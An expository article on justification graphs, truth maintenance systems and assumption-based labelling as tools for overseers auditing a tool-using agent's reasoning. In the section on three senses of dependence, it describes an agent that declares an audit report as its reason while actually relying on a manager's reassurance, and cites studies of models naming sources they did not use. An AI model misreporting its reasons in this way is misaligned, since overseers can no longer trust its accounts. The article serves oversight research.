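# Justification graphs for auditing model reasoning, with lessons from truth maintenance and data provenance

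## What a justification graph records

A justification graph records the reasons behind a set of conclusions. Its nodes are the claims that a reasoner, either a person or a program, holds or derives. Some claims are assumptions, which the reasoner takes as given but may later withdraw. Every other claim has one or more justifications, each a set of claims that together support it. An auditor can use the graph to see why the reasoner reached a conclusion and which conclusions lose their support when an assumption turns out to be wrong.

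AI researchers began building such records in the 1970s, for programs that reasoned with explicit facts and rules. Doyle (1977), in *Truth Maintenance Systems For Problem Solving*, described a system that attaches justifications to facts and uses them to decide which beliefs to keep. De Kleer (1986), in *An Assumption Based TMS*, labelled each item with the sets of assumptions under which it holds. Almeida and Casals (2026), in *From Doyle to AGM*, point out that the theory of belief revision that became dominant after 1985, known as AGM after Alchourrón, Gärdenfors and Makinson, treats derived and underived beliefs alike and has no internal way to mark where a belief came from. Suppose two programs hold the same beliefs, but one reached a conclusion by a single route and the other by two. Losing a premise can then remove the conclusion from the first program but not the second.

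### The release example

Suppose that an agent, here a language model that can call software tools and act on the results, has to decide whether a new version of a program can go out to users. It starts from four assumptions:

- a: the signing key is valid
- b: the build log is authentic
- c: the external audit report is genuine
- d: the auditor re-ran the tests

From these it derives e, "the binary matches the source", and f, "this release is safe to publish". The binary is the compiled file that users download. The graph holds four justifications.

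| Conclusion | Premises, all needed together | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| e | a, b | The log links the binary to the source code, and the key vouches for the signature on the log |
| f | e, a | The binary is what the developers wrote, and a valid key signs it |
| f | c | A genuine audit report clears the release |
| f | c, d | A genuine report clears the release, and the auditor repeated the tests |

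Premises in the same row are joined by AND, so the agent needs both the key and the log to get e. Separate rows for the same conclusion are joined by OR, so any one of the three rows for f is enough. In symbols, e follows from a ∧ b, and f follows from (e ∧ a) ∨ c ∨ (c ∧ d). Substituting a ∧ b for e and simplifying gives (a ∧ b) ∨ c. This shorter formula is enough to determine whether f is supported, but it omits d, so it no longer shows that the agent also had the repeated tests as evidence.

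Current systems use the same structure. *Toward a Compositional Knowledge Architecture for a Shared Organizational Cortex* (Miracle, Georgiou and colleagues, 2026) proposes a store for an organization's judgements. Each derived claim in the store has a set of alternative justifications, and each justification is a set of earlier claims or pieces of evidence. A claim counts as supported when every member of at least one of its justifications is supported, unless a user has overridden the claim.

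A justification records a judgement that its premises are sufficient, but the graph does not test that judgement. If the overseer decides that an audit report is not enough by itself, the row that justifies f from c alone must be removed. The repeated tests then matter, because the audit clears the release only if both c and d hold.

### What an overseer can ask

Shapiro (1998), in *Belief Revision and Truth Maintenance Systems*, lists three tasks for any system of this kind: find the claims that support a given claim, find the claims derived from a given assumption, and delete a claim along with everything derived from it. In the release example, these tasks become four questions.

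To find out why the agent holds f, the overseer reads the three rows for f, then traces e back to its own premises, the key and the log.

All four assumptions appear in justifications for f, but f needs no particular one of them. In its comparison with truth maintenance, *AutoResearch* (2026), a paper on automating research workflows, describes a required premise as one that belongs to every justification. The sets {e, a}, {c} and {c, d} have no member in common, so f has no required premise.

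If c fails, both routes through the audit lose their support. By retracting c, the overseer only stops the report from counting as a reason and does not assert that somebody forged it.

Claims a, b and e survive the withdrawal of c, and so does f, because it still follows from e and a. The assumption d also stays, since the auditor may well have re-run the tests, but it no longer helps support anything. If the signing key then turns out to be invalid as well, e loses its only justification and f loses its last remaining one. Overturning f therefore requires withdrawing c and either a or b.

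### Why a list of arrows is not enough

Many diagrams of reasoning draw an arrow from each premise to the conclusion it supports. The release example would have six arrows, two from a and b to e, and four from a, c, d and e to f. These arrows show every premise correctly, but an overseer cannot use them to answer the last two questions.

*Diagnostic Analysis for Large Language Model Reasoning* (2026) treats arrows as requirements, so an arrow between two steps means that the later step requires the answer to the earlier one. This suits a question with a single line of derivation. Here, though, f would lose its support if the audit report were lost, even though the build evidence is intact. If the arrows were read as alternatives instead, e would wrongly stay supported after the loss of the build log, because the key remains, and f would wrongly stay supported after the loss of both the key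 and the report, because d still points to it.

The graphs that Shapiro describes keep joint premises together by making each justification a vertex. Because a and b jointly justify e, arrows run from both to one justification vertex, and another arrow runs from that vertex to e. Three justification vertices point to f because it has three separate justifications. A directed hypergraph can record the same information without the extra vertices, since one edge can lead from a set of vertices to a single vertex.

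Both kinds of error occur in practice. In *Keep Your Receipts*, Choudhary (2026) had a language model build a database of entities, relations and summaries from 300 cancer-research abstracts, 61 of them from papers since retracted. For each item, the model also had to list alternative sets of evidence, each supposedly sufficient. The prompt for summaries asked what each sentence rested on, but the software stored the answers as one flat list and treated every entry as sufficient for the whole summary. Choudhary then removed the retracted evidence and asked the model five times whether it would still reach each affected summary. The flat lists were wrong in two thirds of the decided cases, always by keeping a summary that the model would no longer produce. That test involved only seven summaries. Across ten further random deletions, the lists were wrong in 41% of 109 decided cases, always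 in the same way. Deleting every item whose list included a withdrawn source removed all the unsupported content from search results, but it also removed items that other evidence still supported and lowered recall, the share of valid results that a search returns, by up to 1.6 percentage points.

### How a language model produces text

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Its context is the tokens available to it at a given moment: the instructions, the user's question, any documents or tool results, and whatever the model has written so far. The network uses the context to compute a probability for each possible next token. The software picks one, usually with some randomness, appends it to the context and runs the network again.

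Attention carries information from one place in the text to another. At each position, the network computes weights over the earlier positions and mixes in information from them according to those weights, and it repeats this in successive layers. A large weight on the word "audit" shows that information could pass from that word at that point in the computation, but not that the audit served as a premise.

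Many models write reasoning text, called a chain of thought, before they answer. This text becomes part of the context, so an intermediate conclusion such as e can affect what comes after it. But the model can reach f without relying on e, because each new token can draw on all the earlier text, including the documents e came from and remarks unrelated to the safety of the release.

*Reasoning in Two Dimensions* (Liu, Zhang and Lei, 2026) compares two graphs of the same chain of thought. In the full graph, every step has all earlier steps as its parents, because the model can condition on all of them. In the semantic graph, a step's parents are only a minimal set of earlier steps from which a reader could derive it, given the question. If the agent wrote out its six claims in the order a to f, the full graph would contain 15 arrows, five of them into f. The semantic graph would keep joint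 premises together as a hyperedge, but it allows only one supporting set per step. It could therefore record that f follows from e and a, or that f follows from c, but not both.

### Three senses of "depends on"

When a rule in a symbolic program derives e from a and b, the program can store a and b as the justification in the same operation. The premises that suffice for e, the premises on record and the premises the program used are then the same. With a language model all three can differ, so "e depends on a" could mean that a belongs to a set of premises that suffices for e, that the graph records a as a premise for e, or that the model used a to reach e.

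*Logical support* is a set of premises that suffices to derive the conclusion, whether or not the model used them. *Declared support* is what a text or record gives as the basis for the conclusion. *Causal reliance* is the dependence of the model's output on an input or internal state, which an experimenter tests by changing that input or state and observing the output.

Suppose the agent's context contains the key check, the build log, the audit report and a message from the release manager saying "I'm sure this one is fine." The agent writes that the release is safe because the audit report is genuine. When rerun without the report, it still approves the release, but when rerun without the manager's message, it refuses. The logical support for f is either the key check and build log together or the audit report alone. The declared support is the report. The causal reliance is on the message,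 which is not evidence of safety.

*From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of how researchers trace what agents do, makes the same distinction between cause and support, since a false item in an agent's memory can cause an action while supporting nothing. The survey also labels each link in a graph by its origin. The software running the agent can log that a tool call produced a certain output. A person or another model can infer a link afterwards, from the content or by experiment. A link taken from the agent's own explanation is only declared, and the survey ranks it as the weakest.

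Measurements show that declared support and causal reliance sometimes differ. In *Cited but Not Consulted*, Sadhu, Arora and Seth (2026) replaced the named precedent in US court excerpts with a neutral placeholder, and the models they tested changed their choice of legal holding in at most 21.7% of cases. The rest of each excerpt stayed in place, so some of the unchanged answers may have had other good support.

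That last possibility is a general difficulty for causal tests. In *Did the Model Use That?*, Zhou, Sang and colleagues (2026) record a model's answer with a piece of information present, then sample four answers without it. They count the information as non-influential if the original answer was not the one it pointed to. Otherwise, they count it as influential if at most one of the four samples matches the original answer, count it as non-influential if three or four match, and leave the case unscored if two match. By this definition, information that only reinforces an answer the model would have given anyway has no influence.

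Removing one assumption at a time fails to show influence when an agent would approve the release on either the build evidence or the audit report alone. Removing only the report does not change the decision, and neither does removing only the build log. Every assumption therefore appears non-influential, although the agent would refuse if it had none of them. An experimenter can discover that either source is enough only by removing assumptions in combination. Four assumptions allow 16 combinations of present and absent (f has logical support in ten of them), and each further assumption doubles the number.

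Causal tests can also miss a lack of logical support. The re-derivation test in Choudhary's study checks whether the model would still produce an item from the remaining sources. The model may fill in the missing evidence from what it learned in training. The item then passes the test even though no remaining source supports it.

### Sound and complete records

A record is sound if it contains no false dependencies and complete if it includes every real one. Whether a record is sound or complete depends on which of the three senses is used. The agent's sentence about the audit report is a complete record of the agent's declared support, but it is neither a sound nor a complete record of the agent's causal reliance.

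Zhou and colleagues count two kinds of error in a model's statement of what its answer relied on, and they correspond closely to these properties. A false attribution names information that made no difference, which makes the statement unsound, and an omission leaves out information that did, which makes it incomplete. A low rate of one error is little evidence of a low rate of the other. GPT-5 mini acknowledged a user's suggestion in 71% of cases when the suggestion had changed its answer, but also in 65% of cases when it had not.

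A justification graph can easily avoid either false dependencies or missing ones if the other error is allowed. An empty graph has no false dependencies. A graph with arrows from every step in a chain of thought to all later steps misses no link between steps, but an overseer who took each arrow as a requirement would have to withdraw everything written after the first bad premise.

What an error does to a retraction depends on where in the graph it sits.

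| | Within one justification (AND) | Among alternative justifications (OR) |
|---|---|---|
| False entry | Recording e as needing a, b and d: if d fails, the overseer withdraws e needlessly | Recording f as following from d alone: if a and c fail, the overseer keeps f with nothing behind it |
| Missing entry | Recording e as following from a alone: if b fails, the overseer keeps e wrongly | Leaving out the route from e and a to f: if c fails, the overseer withdraws f needlessly |

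So a designer who knows which mistake is worse can choose which one to risk. Choudhary's software stores at most eight alternative sets per item and discards the largest. Discarding sets can cause the software to delete an item needlessly, but never to keep one it should have deleted.

Missing premises are harder to guard against, because people and models leave so much unsaid. The step from a and b to e assumes that nobody tampered with the machine that compiled the program. If the graph doesn't record that premise, e and the route from e to f stay in place even after someone discovers tampering. Miracle and colleagues address part of the problem with a system that searches for evidence for each precondition of a new claim. If it finds evidence, the precondition joins the claim's justifications, so losing the evidence affects the claim. Otherwise, the precondition stays outside the dependency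 graph, and the system must display it beside the claim wherever anyone uses the claim. This helps only with preconditions that a person or model has thought to write down.

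## How justification-based truth maintenance withdraws beliefs

A justification-based truth maintenance system determines which claims a program should currently hold, and updates them whenever a justification is added or removed. Jon Doyle developed the best-known one at MIT and published the full account in 1979. An earlier memo, *A Glimpse of Truth Maintenance* (Doyle, 1978), describes programs that mix deduction with other computation and scatter pieces of their deductions through the code. Doyle's system collects those pieces in one place and uses them to keep the program's beliefs up to date.

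### A store that does not check its contents

A problem solver draws inferences, and a separate program, the maintenance system, records each one as a justification. *An Assumption Based TMS* describes this record as a cache, since the solver never has to repeat an inference. In *Truth Maintenance*, McAllester (1990) considered the idea of an independent module more influential than any particular mechanism inside it. Some current agent memories keep the same separation.

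The maintenance system has no access to what the claims mean, and it handles the six claims in the release example as bare names. If the problem solver reported that a claim about the weather in Oslo justifies f, "this release is safe to publish", the system would store that justification and keep f for as long as it kept the weather claim. So an auditor still has to judge the justifications.

The system can also hold logically inconsistent beliefs, such as "the key is valid" and "the key is not valid", unless the problem solver has marked that combination as a contradiction. For this reason, Doyle (1983), in *The Ins and Outs of Reason Maintenance*, called "reason maintenance" a less deceptive name than "truth maintenance".

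### IN, OUT and well-founded support

Every claim in the store is labeled IN if the program currently holds it and OUT otherwise. OUT does not mean false, because the negation of a claim is a separate claim with its own label, and both can be OUT.

The usual form of justification is the support list, which Doyle (1992), in *Reason Maintenance and Belief Revision*, writes as an IN-list, an OUT-list and a conclusion. A support-list justification is valid when every claim on its IN-list is IN and every claim on its OUT-list is OUT. The release example has four, all with empty OUT-lists:

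- ({a, b}, {}, e)
- ({e, a}, {}, f)
- ({c}, {}, f)
- ({c, d}, {}, f)

Each of the assumptions a to d also has an unconditional justification, meaning one with both lists empty, such as ({}, {}, a). Nothing can make such a justification invalid, so the assumption stays IN until someone deletes the justification.

A labelling is acceptable if it meets two conditions. First, the conclusion of every valid justification must be IN. Second, every IN claim must have well-founded support, which means a non-circular argument. The second condition holds if the IN claims can be ordered so that each has a valid justification whose IN-list contains only earlier claims. In the release example, the order a, b, c, d, e, f works.

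The second condition prevents claims from being IN when their only support is each other. Suppose the agent adds g, "the build machine is free of malware", and h, "the virus scanner on that machine works". The scanner found nothing, so h supports g. Malware would have disabled the scanner, so g supports h. If both are IN, each has a valid justification and the first condition holds. But no order is possible, because whichever claim comes first needs the other one before it, so both must be OUT. If a technician's inspection, i, gives g separate support, the order i, g, h works and both claims come IN. The record may contain circular justifications, which Doyle notes arise quite naturally in most problems, but a circle alone can't make a claim IN.

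### Withdrawing assumptions from the release example

A simple way to withdraw a claim is to follow the arrows forward from it and mark everything OUT, except claims that have another justification. Shapiro outlines this method, but taken literally, it gives the wrong result for the build machine. When the inspection i is withdrawn, the method stops at g because h still justifies it. Both g and h then stay IN, even though nothing outside the pair supports them.

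Doyle's procedure avoids the mistake by suspending judgement on all the affected claims before it labels any of them. Doyle described it only informally. Beck (2017), in *Reviewing Justification-based Truth Maintenance Systems from a Logic Programming Perspective*, wrote it out as pseudocode and added a routine for removing justifications. For each IN claim, the system marks one valid justification as the current support. A removal then takes four steps:

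1. Delete the justification. If its conclusion is already OUT, or has a different justification as its current support, stop.
2. Set the conclusion to "unknown", along with every claim whose label rests on it directly or through other claims.
3. Label each unknown claim IN if one of its justifications is already valid, or OUT if all of them are already invalid. Each new label may settle further claims.
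4. If some claims are still unknown, choose labels for them by treating unknown claims as OUT, and reopen earlier choices if a later one upsets them.

In the case of g and h, step 3 leaves both unknown because each waits for the other. Step 4 then labels them OUT.

In the release example, suppose the current support for f is the audit report alone, ({c}, {}, f). The overseer withdraws c by deleting its unconditional justification. The system sets c and f to unknown. No justification for c remains, so c goes OUT. Both justifications for f that depend on the audit are now invalid, but e and a are IN, so ({e, a}, {}, f) is valid. f comes back IN with that justification as its new support. The system does not relabel a, b, d or e.

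Now suppose we restore c and f's original support and withdraw a instead. Because e's label depends on a, the system sets a and e to unknown and then marks both OUT. It leaves f unchanged, since its current support is still the report.

If the overseer withdraws c first and then a, the second withdrawal reaches further, because f now rests on e and a.

| Withdrawal | Claims set to unknown | Final labels |
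|---|---|---|
| c only | c, f | c OUT; a, b, d, e and f IN |
| a only | a, e | a and e OUT; b, c, d and f IN |
| c, then a | c and f, then a, e and f | a, c, e and f OUT; b and d IN |

The four justifications for e and f stay in the store throughout. If the key proves valid, restoring a brings back e and f without the problem solver having to derive them again.

The mark for current support saves work, but it is a poor explanation alone. At the start, it showed the report as the support for f and left out the build evidence, which was just as good. An overseer who wants to know what would overturn f has to read all the justifications. The system also keeps only one labelling at a time, so comparing "without c" with "without a" means relabelling and then undoing the change. Assumption-based systems can track many such contexts at once.

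### Defaults

So far every OUT-list has been empty. Putting a claim on an OUT-list lets the program believe something because it has no evidence against it. Doyle had already included this idea in the 1977 design. Let j be "a revocation notice for the signing key is known". The agent can then replace the unconditional justification for a with ({}, {j}, a), which lets it believe the key is valid as long as no revocation notice is known.

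If the problem solver finds a notice, it adds the justification ({}, {}, j). The claim j comes IN, which makes the justification for a invalid, so a and e go OUT. Logicians call this kind of reasoning non-monotonic because new information can remove old conclusions. If the notice turns out to be fake, deleting the justification for j brings a and e back IN.

An auditor should read such a default narrowly, because the label OUT on j means only that the store contains no valid reason to believe there is a notice. The agent may have searched the revocation list and found nothing, or it may never have looked. A careful designer would put "the agent checked the revocation list today" on the IN-list of the same justification, so that the belief that the key is valid also depends on the search.

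### Graphs with no labelling, or with two

OUT-lists can also make the two conditions impossible to meet. Suppose a company's rule is to flag for review every release that has no flag. With k as "this release has a flag for review", the rule becomes ({}, {k}, k). If k is OUT, the justification is valid and k must be IN. If k is IN, the justification is invalid and nothing supports k, so neither label is acceptable. The rule makes sense as an instruction because the flag is missing before the action and present afterwards, but a justification graph describes a single moment.

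Beck shows that Doyle's algorithm does not reliably detect such cases. If a claim is justified only by its own absence, the algorithm labels it IN and records the claim as its own support. The algorithm runs forever on a slightly longer loop, in which one claim holds unless a second does and the second follows from the first.

A different problem arises when each of two claims holds unless the other does. If the agent trusts one build log unless it trusts a second, and trusts the second unless it trusts the first, either log may be labelled IN, but not both. Doyle's system chooses labels close to its previous ones, though not always the closest possible. Two agents with identical justifications can therefore hold different beliefs if they learned things in a different order, so an auditor needs a copy of the labels as well as the justifications.

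In 1983 Doyle showed that a program can check a proposed labelling in polynomial time, meaning that the time grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the record. It was still unknown whether a program could construct an acceptable labelling that quickly. In 1990 Charles Elkan proved, in a theorem that Beck restates, that deciding whether a set of justifications has any acceptable labelling is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case. The problem is still NP-complete when the program starts with an acceptable labelling and one justification is added.

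The theorem covers records with unrestricted OUT-lists, but many records are much easier to label. Ben-Eliyahu (1996), in *A Hierarchy of Tractable Subsets for Computing Stable Models*, recalls that if no cycle of dependencies passes through an OUT-list, there is exactly one acceptable labelling, and a program can find it in time proportional to the record's length. The release example is in this easier class, with or without the revocation default. So is any record whose OUT-lists are all empty, even if it contains cycles like the one between g and h.

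Outside the easy class, the number of different claims on OUT-lists limits the work needed to find acceptable labellings. Ben-Eliyahu proves that with k such claims there are at most 2^k acceptable labellings, and that a program can find them all by trying each combination of labels for those k claims. A record with thousands of claims but only ten on OUT-lists needs at most 1,024 trials. McAllester reports that most practical applications, such as fault diagnosis, did not use non-monotonic justifications.

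### Tracing a contradiction to its assumptions

The overseer in these examples already knew which claim to withdraw, but often a reasoner knows only that something has gone wrong. The older remedy was chronological backtracking, which undoes the most recent choice, tries again, and then moves back to the choice before it. Shapiro imagines a program that has accepted 100 claims in order and runs into a contradiction on adding the 101st. If the third claim caused the contradiction, the program has to withdraw 98 claims, one after another, before it reaches that one.

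*Forward Reasoning and Dependency-Directed Backtracking in a System for Computer-Aided Circuit Analysis* (Stallman and Sussman, 1976) describes a program that analysed electronic circuits by applying rules to known facts. The program attached a justification to each deduced fact, recording the rule and the earlier facts that produced it. Users could read these justifications to see how the rules had worked on a problem. When an analysis failed, the program used them to skip irrelevant claims and so reduce the search, a method that Stallman and Sussman named dependency-directed backtracking.

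Doyle built the method into the maintenance system and had it keep a permanent record of each failure. Suppose b, "the build log is authentic", holds by default unless the log is suspect, and c, "the external audit report is genuine", holds by default unless the report is suspect. The problem solver then finds that the log and the report give different fingerprints for the same binary. If the log were authentic and the report genuine, their fingerprints would match, so the solver records a contradiction with three premises: b, c and the mismatch.

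The backtracker follows the contradiction back to its assumptions, b and c, and picks one to defeat, say c. It adds a justification for "the report is suspect", the claim on c's OUT-list, without deleting anything. The new justification says that if the log is authentic and the fingerprints differ, the report is suspect. That claim comes IN, so c goes OUT, and the contradiction goes OUT with it. The claim f stays IN because the build evidence still supports it.

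The new justification stops the program from running into the same conflict again and makes the choice reversible. If investigators later find that someone altered the log, b goes OUT, the case against the report loses its support, and c comes back IN. If the designer had worded the claim on the OUT-list as "the report is forged", the backtracker would have recorded an accusation without any evidence of forgery, only because it had to give up one of two claims.

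Nothing in this graph favours the log over the report. Doyle (1983) describes the backtracker's choice as a heuristic based on the structure of the arguments, and Shapiro mentions a system that shows the user every claim that could be at fault. Tracing dependencies narrows the search to those claims, but finding the false one takes further evidence or a ranking of the sources.

The method is also limited because the backtracker defeats only assumptions that rest on an OUT-list (Doyle, 1992). If b and c had unconditional justifications, as in the original release example, the backtracker would leave the contradiction IN, and a person or the problem solver would have to delete something.

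Beck raises the problem that a labelling that is acceptable with the added justifications may not be acceptable under the problem solver's justifications alone. In the fingerprint example, the original record contains no reason to call the report suspect. An auditor therefore needs to know which entries came from the solver's inferences and which from the backtracker's repairs.

### Whether a reasoner should keep its reasons

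All this bookkeeping takes memory and time, and some philosophers have doubted that a rational reasoner needs it. On the foundations view, a reasoner should hold a derived belief only if they have a non-circular argument for it from more basic beliefs. On the coherence view, a reasoner may keep a belief as long as it fits with their other beliefs, wherever it came from. The AGM theory of belief revision is the leading formal version of this view. Gilbert Harman's 1986 book *Change in View* and a 1990 paper by Peter Gärdenfors argued for coherence and used Doyle's system as their main example of the foundations view. Doyle replied to them in 1992.

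Both critics appealed to psychology experiments showing that people rarely remember why they believe something and often go on believing it after learning that the original evidence was worthless. Doyle accepted the findings but denied that they count against a tool. People may well prefer a system that reasons differently from them if they do better with its help.

Harman also held that a person may keep a belief until a special reason arises to give it up, whereas a foundations reasoner drops it as soon as its support is gone. Doyle replied that a maintenance system can imitate Harman's policy with a default. The first time a claim comes IN, the system adds a justification whose OUT-list contains "someone has directly challenged this claim". In the release example, f would then stay IN even if both the report and the key were lost. An overseer could at least see from the record that f rested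 only on the lack of a challenge.

Gärdenfors's main objection to keeping track of where beliefs come from was that it is "intellectually extremely costly". He also thought the benefit small, because people seldom withdraw a justification. His alternative was an entrenchment ordering, which ranks beliefs by how reluctant the reasoner should be to give them up. Doyle pointed out that Gärdenfors had not compared how much computation the two methods need. With empty OUT-lists, relabelling takes time at worst proportional to the cube of the number of claims. Revision with a fixed entrenchment ordering can take exponential time, and a reasoner that keeps learning would have to update the ordering too. Doyle could not calculate how much work those updates take, but argued that if an ordering contains all the information in the reasons, keeping it current should take about as much work as keeping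 the reasons. Almeida and Casals also count AGM revision as intractable in the worst case, and add that the theory gives little guidance on where a reasoner should get its ordering. Gärdenfors's doubt about the benefit applies less to auditing, because an overseer usually consults a justification graph when some source has failed and justifications have to be withdrawn.

Gärdenfors's last argument was that an entrenchment ordering already contains the reasons for beliefs. Suppose someone believes that it is raining, that Oscar wears his hat if it rains, and that Oscar is wearing his hat. If they give up the belief about rain, the ordering determines whether they also give up the belief about the hat. Gärdenfors used the philosopher Wolfgang Spohn's definition, under which one belief is a reason for another if giving up the first means giving up the second. He admitted that this definition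 allows circular reasons.

Doyle found a more damaging fault in the definition, which works only when a belief has a single reason. In the release example, f is still believed after any one of the claims a to e is removed, so by this definition none of them is a reason for f. Experiments that remove one input at a time from a language model's context have the same weakness. Doyle doubted that any definition based only on the relative ranking of two beliefs and their logical combinations could fix this. Pollock and Gillies later reached a similar conclusion by another route in *Belief Revision and Epistemology*, arguing that explaining rational revision requires the arguments behind beliefs as well as the beliefs and their logical relations.

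In Doyle's later designs, a reasoner consulted its recorded reasons only when convenient, so it could keep a belief after the belief had lost its support. He proposed treating the record and the rule for revising beliefs as separate choices. An agent could then revise its beliefs by coherence and still store its justifications for whoever checks its work.

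## How assumption-based truth maintenance tracks sets of assumptions

While writing programs that find faults in electronic circuits, Johan de Kleer ran into the limits of keeping only one labelling at a time. Such a program starts by assuming that every component works, and from this it predicts how the circuit should behave. When a measurement contradicts a prediction, at least one of the assumptions behind the prediction is false, but it isn't yet clear which. To choose the most informative next measurement, the program has to compare several possible faults, so its database must hold predictions that contradict one another.

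*An Assumption Based TMS* proposes storing with each claim the sets of assumptions from which it follows. A program that does this is called an assumption-based truth maintenance system, or ATMS. To switch hypotheses, the problem solver only has to check which claims follow from a different set of assumptions.

### Environments, labels and nogoods

An environment is a set of assumptions, and a claim holds in an environment if the recorded justifications lead from those assumptions to the claim. The release example has 16 environments. With n assumptions there are 2^n environments, which is too many to list when n is large.

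The basic ATMS has no OUT-lists, so extra assumptions never defeat a conclusion. If f ("this release is safe to publish") holds in {c}, it also holds in {c, d} and {a, c}, as long as those sets are consistent. The ATMS therefore needs to store only the minimal environments in which a claim holds, and this list is the claim's label. The label of f is {a, b}, {c}.

A nogood is an environment from which a contradiction follows, and any environment that contains a nogood is inconsistent too. A context is the set of assumptions in a consistent environment plus everything that follows from them. For example, the context of {a, b} contains a, b, e and f.

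A correct label has four properties:

- It is sound if the claim follows from every environment in it. Adding {d} to the label of f would make it unsound.
- It is complete if every consistent environment in which the claim holds contains at least one environment from the label. Leaving out {a, b} would make the label of f incomplete.
- It is consistent if none of its environments contains a nogood.
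- It is minimal if none of its environments contains another. Listing {c, d} beside {c} would break this rule.

These properties concern only the recorded justifications, which an auditor still has to judge.

With a correct label, checking whether f holds under a consistent set of assumptions takes only a subset test, which passes if the set contains {a, b} or {c}. De Kleer's program stores each set as a string with one bit per assumption, which makes the test very fast.

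An empty label means the claim holds in no consistent environment the system has found. A claim that needs no assumptions, such as an undisputed observation, instead has a label containing one environment, the empty set.

### Calculating a label

Each assumption starts with a label containing only itself, so the label of a is {a}. When the problem solver reports a new justification, the system updates the labels in four steps:

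1. Take one environment from the label of each premise and form their union. Do this for every possible combination.
2. Discard the unions that contain a nogood and add the rest to the conclusion's label.
3. Discard any environment in that label that contains another.
4. If the label has changed, repeat the steps for every justification that has this claim as a premise.

If the conclusion is a contradiction, the unions are new nogoods, and the system removes any environment that contains a nogood from every label. The process always ends because a finite set of assumptions has a finite number of environments.

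In the release example, the four justifications produce these labels:

| Justification | Union | Result |
|---|---|---|
| e from a and b | {a, b} | e has the label {a, b} |
| f from e and a | {a, b} | f has the label {a, b} |
| f from c | {c} | f has the label {a, b}, {c} |
| f from c and d | {c, d} | No change, because {c, d} contains {c} |

Step 1 takes more work when the premises have several environments each. In an example from *An Assumption Based TMS*, one premise has the label {A, B}, {B, C, D}, the other has {A, C}, {D, E}, and {A, B, E} is a nogood. There are four unions:

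- {A, B, C}
- {A, B, D, E}, which contains the nogood
- {A, B, C, D}, which contains {A, B, C}
- {B, C, D, E}

The conclusion's label is therefore {A, B, C}, {B, C, D, E}.

The final labels do not depend on the order in which the problem solver supplies its justifications. Two agents with the same assumptions and justifications therefore have the same labels, which Doyle's system could not guarantee.

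Circular justifications need no special treatment either. When "the build machine is free of malware" and "the virus scanner works" support only each other, both labels stay empty because neither claim has an environment to pass on. If a technician's inspection also supports the first claim, the inspection's environment is added to that claim's label and then to the second's. Passing it back to the first claim changes nothing, so the updating stops.

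### When two sources conflict

Suppose the company lets a release skip manual review if the build evidence and the audit report both support it. Let g now stand for "this release can skip manual review", with e and c as its premises. The label of g is {a, b, c}, the union of {a, b} and {c}.

The problem solver then finds the fingerprint mismatch between the build log and the audit report, and records the same contradiction as before, from b, c and the mismatch. The mismatch is an observation with the empty set as its environment, so the union of the three environments is {b, c}, which becomes a nogood. The only environment of g contains both b and c, so it is removed and g's label is left empty. Neither {a, b} nor {c} contains the nogood, so f keeps both environments.

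At this point the ATMS keeps both the log and the report, in separate contexts, whereas Doyle's backtracker would have had to retract one of them. The largest consistent sets of assumptions are now {a, b, d} and {a, c, d}. The claim f holds in both, e holds only in the first, and g holds in neither. An overseer can see that the release needs manual review before anyone finds out which source is wrong.

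The two environments of f no longer reinforce each other, since the log and the report can't both be right. Both could be wrong, and then f would have no support.

### Why labels grow so large

The growth comes from step 1, which multiplies the numbers of environments in the premises' labels. Suppose a release needs a test result for each platform, and either of two laboratories can supply each result. With three platforms, "all platforms passed" has 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 environments, one for each choice of laboratories. With 10 platforms it has 1,024, and with 20 it has more than a million, although the record then contains only 40 assumptions and 41 justifications. The system can't discard any of these environments, because none contains another.

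Limiting the length of each justification doesn't stop labels from growing too large. In *Focusing ATMS Problem-Solving*, Ngair and Provan (1992) joined 16 claims, each with two environments, using 31 short justifications. The last claim's label has 65,536 environments, while all the other labels together have 656. Their program ran out of memory after about 100 minutes. Limiting the length of chains of justifications doesn't help either, because a single long justification can produce the same growth. Limiting both would work, but few interesting problems fit within such limits.

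Ngair and Provan's upper limit on the running time is exponential in the number of assumptions but polynomial in the number of claims and the length of the record. With 12 assumptions, no label can have more than 924 environments, however many claims an agent derives. A designer can therefore keep labels manageable by treating only a few claims as open to withdrawal, but the labels then can't show what depends on the other claims.

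Updating a label can be hard even if the result is short. Furuya and Miyano (1992) proved in *NP-complete Problems on Label Updating Calculation in ATMS* that deciding whether one new justification yields even one consistent environment is NP-complete, even when its premises already have labels.

Furuya and Miyano's proof starts from a standard NP-complete problem, deciding whether some choice of true and false for a set of variables satisfies every clause in a list. Each clause requires at least one of three settings, such as "x is true, y is false or z is true". They represent each variable by two assumptions, one for true and one for false, and make the pair a nogood. They turn each clause into a premise whose label lists the clause's three settings. A consistent union then contains a listed setting from every clause without making any variable both true and false, so finding one solves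 the original problem.

Furuya and Miyano also proved that, even without nogoods, it is NP-complete to decide whether a new justification adds any environment that the conclusion's label doesn't already cover. Both proofs use a justification with many premises. With only two or three premises, a program can try every combination of the premises' environments in time polynomial in the size of their labels, but those labels may already be enormous.

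Selman and Levesque (1990), in *Abductive and Default Reasoning*, concluded that the ATMS's method of listing all explanations probably can't be improved. Eiter and Makino, in *On Computing all Abductive Explanations*, found a faster method for a related task, in which an explanation may start from any claim. The set {e, a} would then count as an explanation of f alongside {a, b}. Their algorithm finds each further explanation in time polynomial in the size of the record and the number already found. If explanations may use only a chosen set of assumptions, as in a label, no algorithm can list them all in time polynomial in the combined size of the record and the list, unless P = NP.

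Researchers have disagreed about how often this matters in practice. Provan (1988) proved in *The Computational Complexity of Assumption-Based Truth Maintenance Systems* that almost all Boolean expressions have exponentially many minimal supports, and argued that moderately large problems would be infeasible unless restructured. But only a vanishing share of Boolean expressions can be written as justifications without OUT-lists, so the theorem is weak evidence about ordinary records. De Kleer considered the ATMS practical with 1,000 assumptions because small nogoods often rule out most combinations. A record of mostly compatible evidence would have fewer nogoods to keep its labels short.

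Adding defaults can make the number of environments grow exponentially again. Ngair and Provan examined a scheme that pairs each assumption with a second one representing its absence. Another claim requires one member of every pair, so with n pairs it has 2^n environments.

### Keeping labels manageable

Ngair and Provan shorten labels by keeping only environments with low scores. An environment's score, such as its number of assumptions, never falls when the environment gains an assumption. Their program discards every union that scores above a limit and raises the limit if more results are needed. A union never scores lower than the environments it combines, so discarding environments above the limit can't lose a union within it. The labels remain sound, consistent and minimal, but they are complete only up to the limit.

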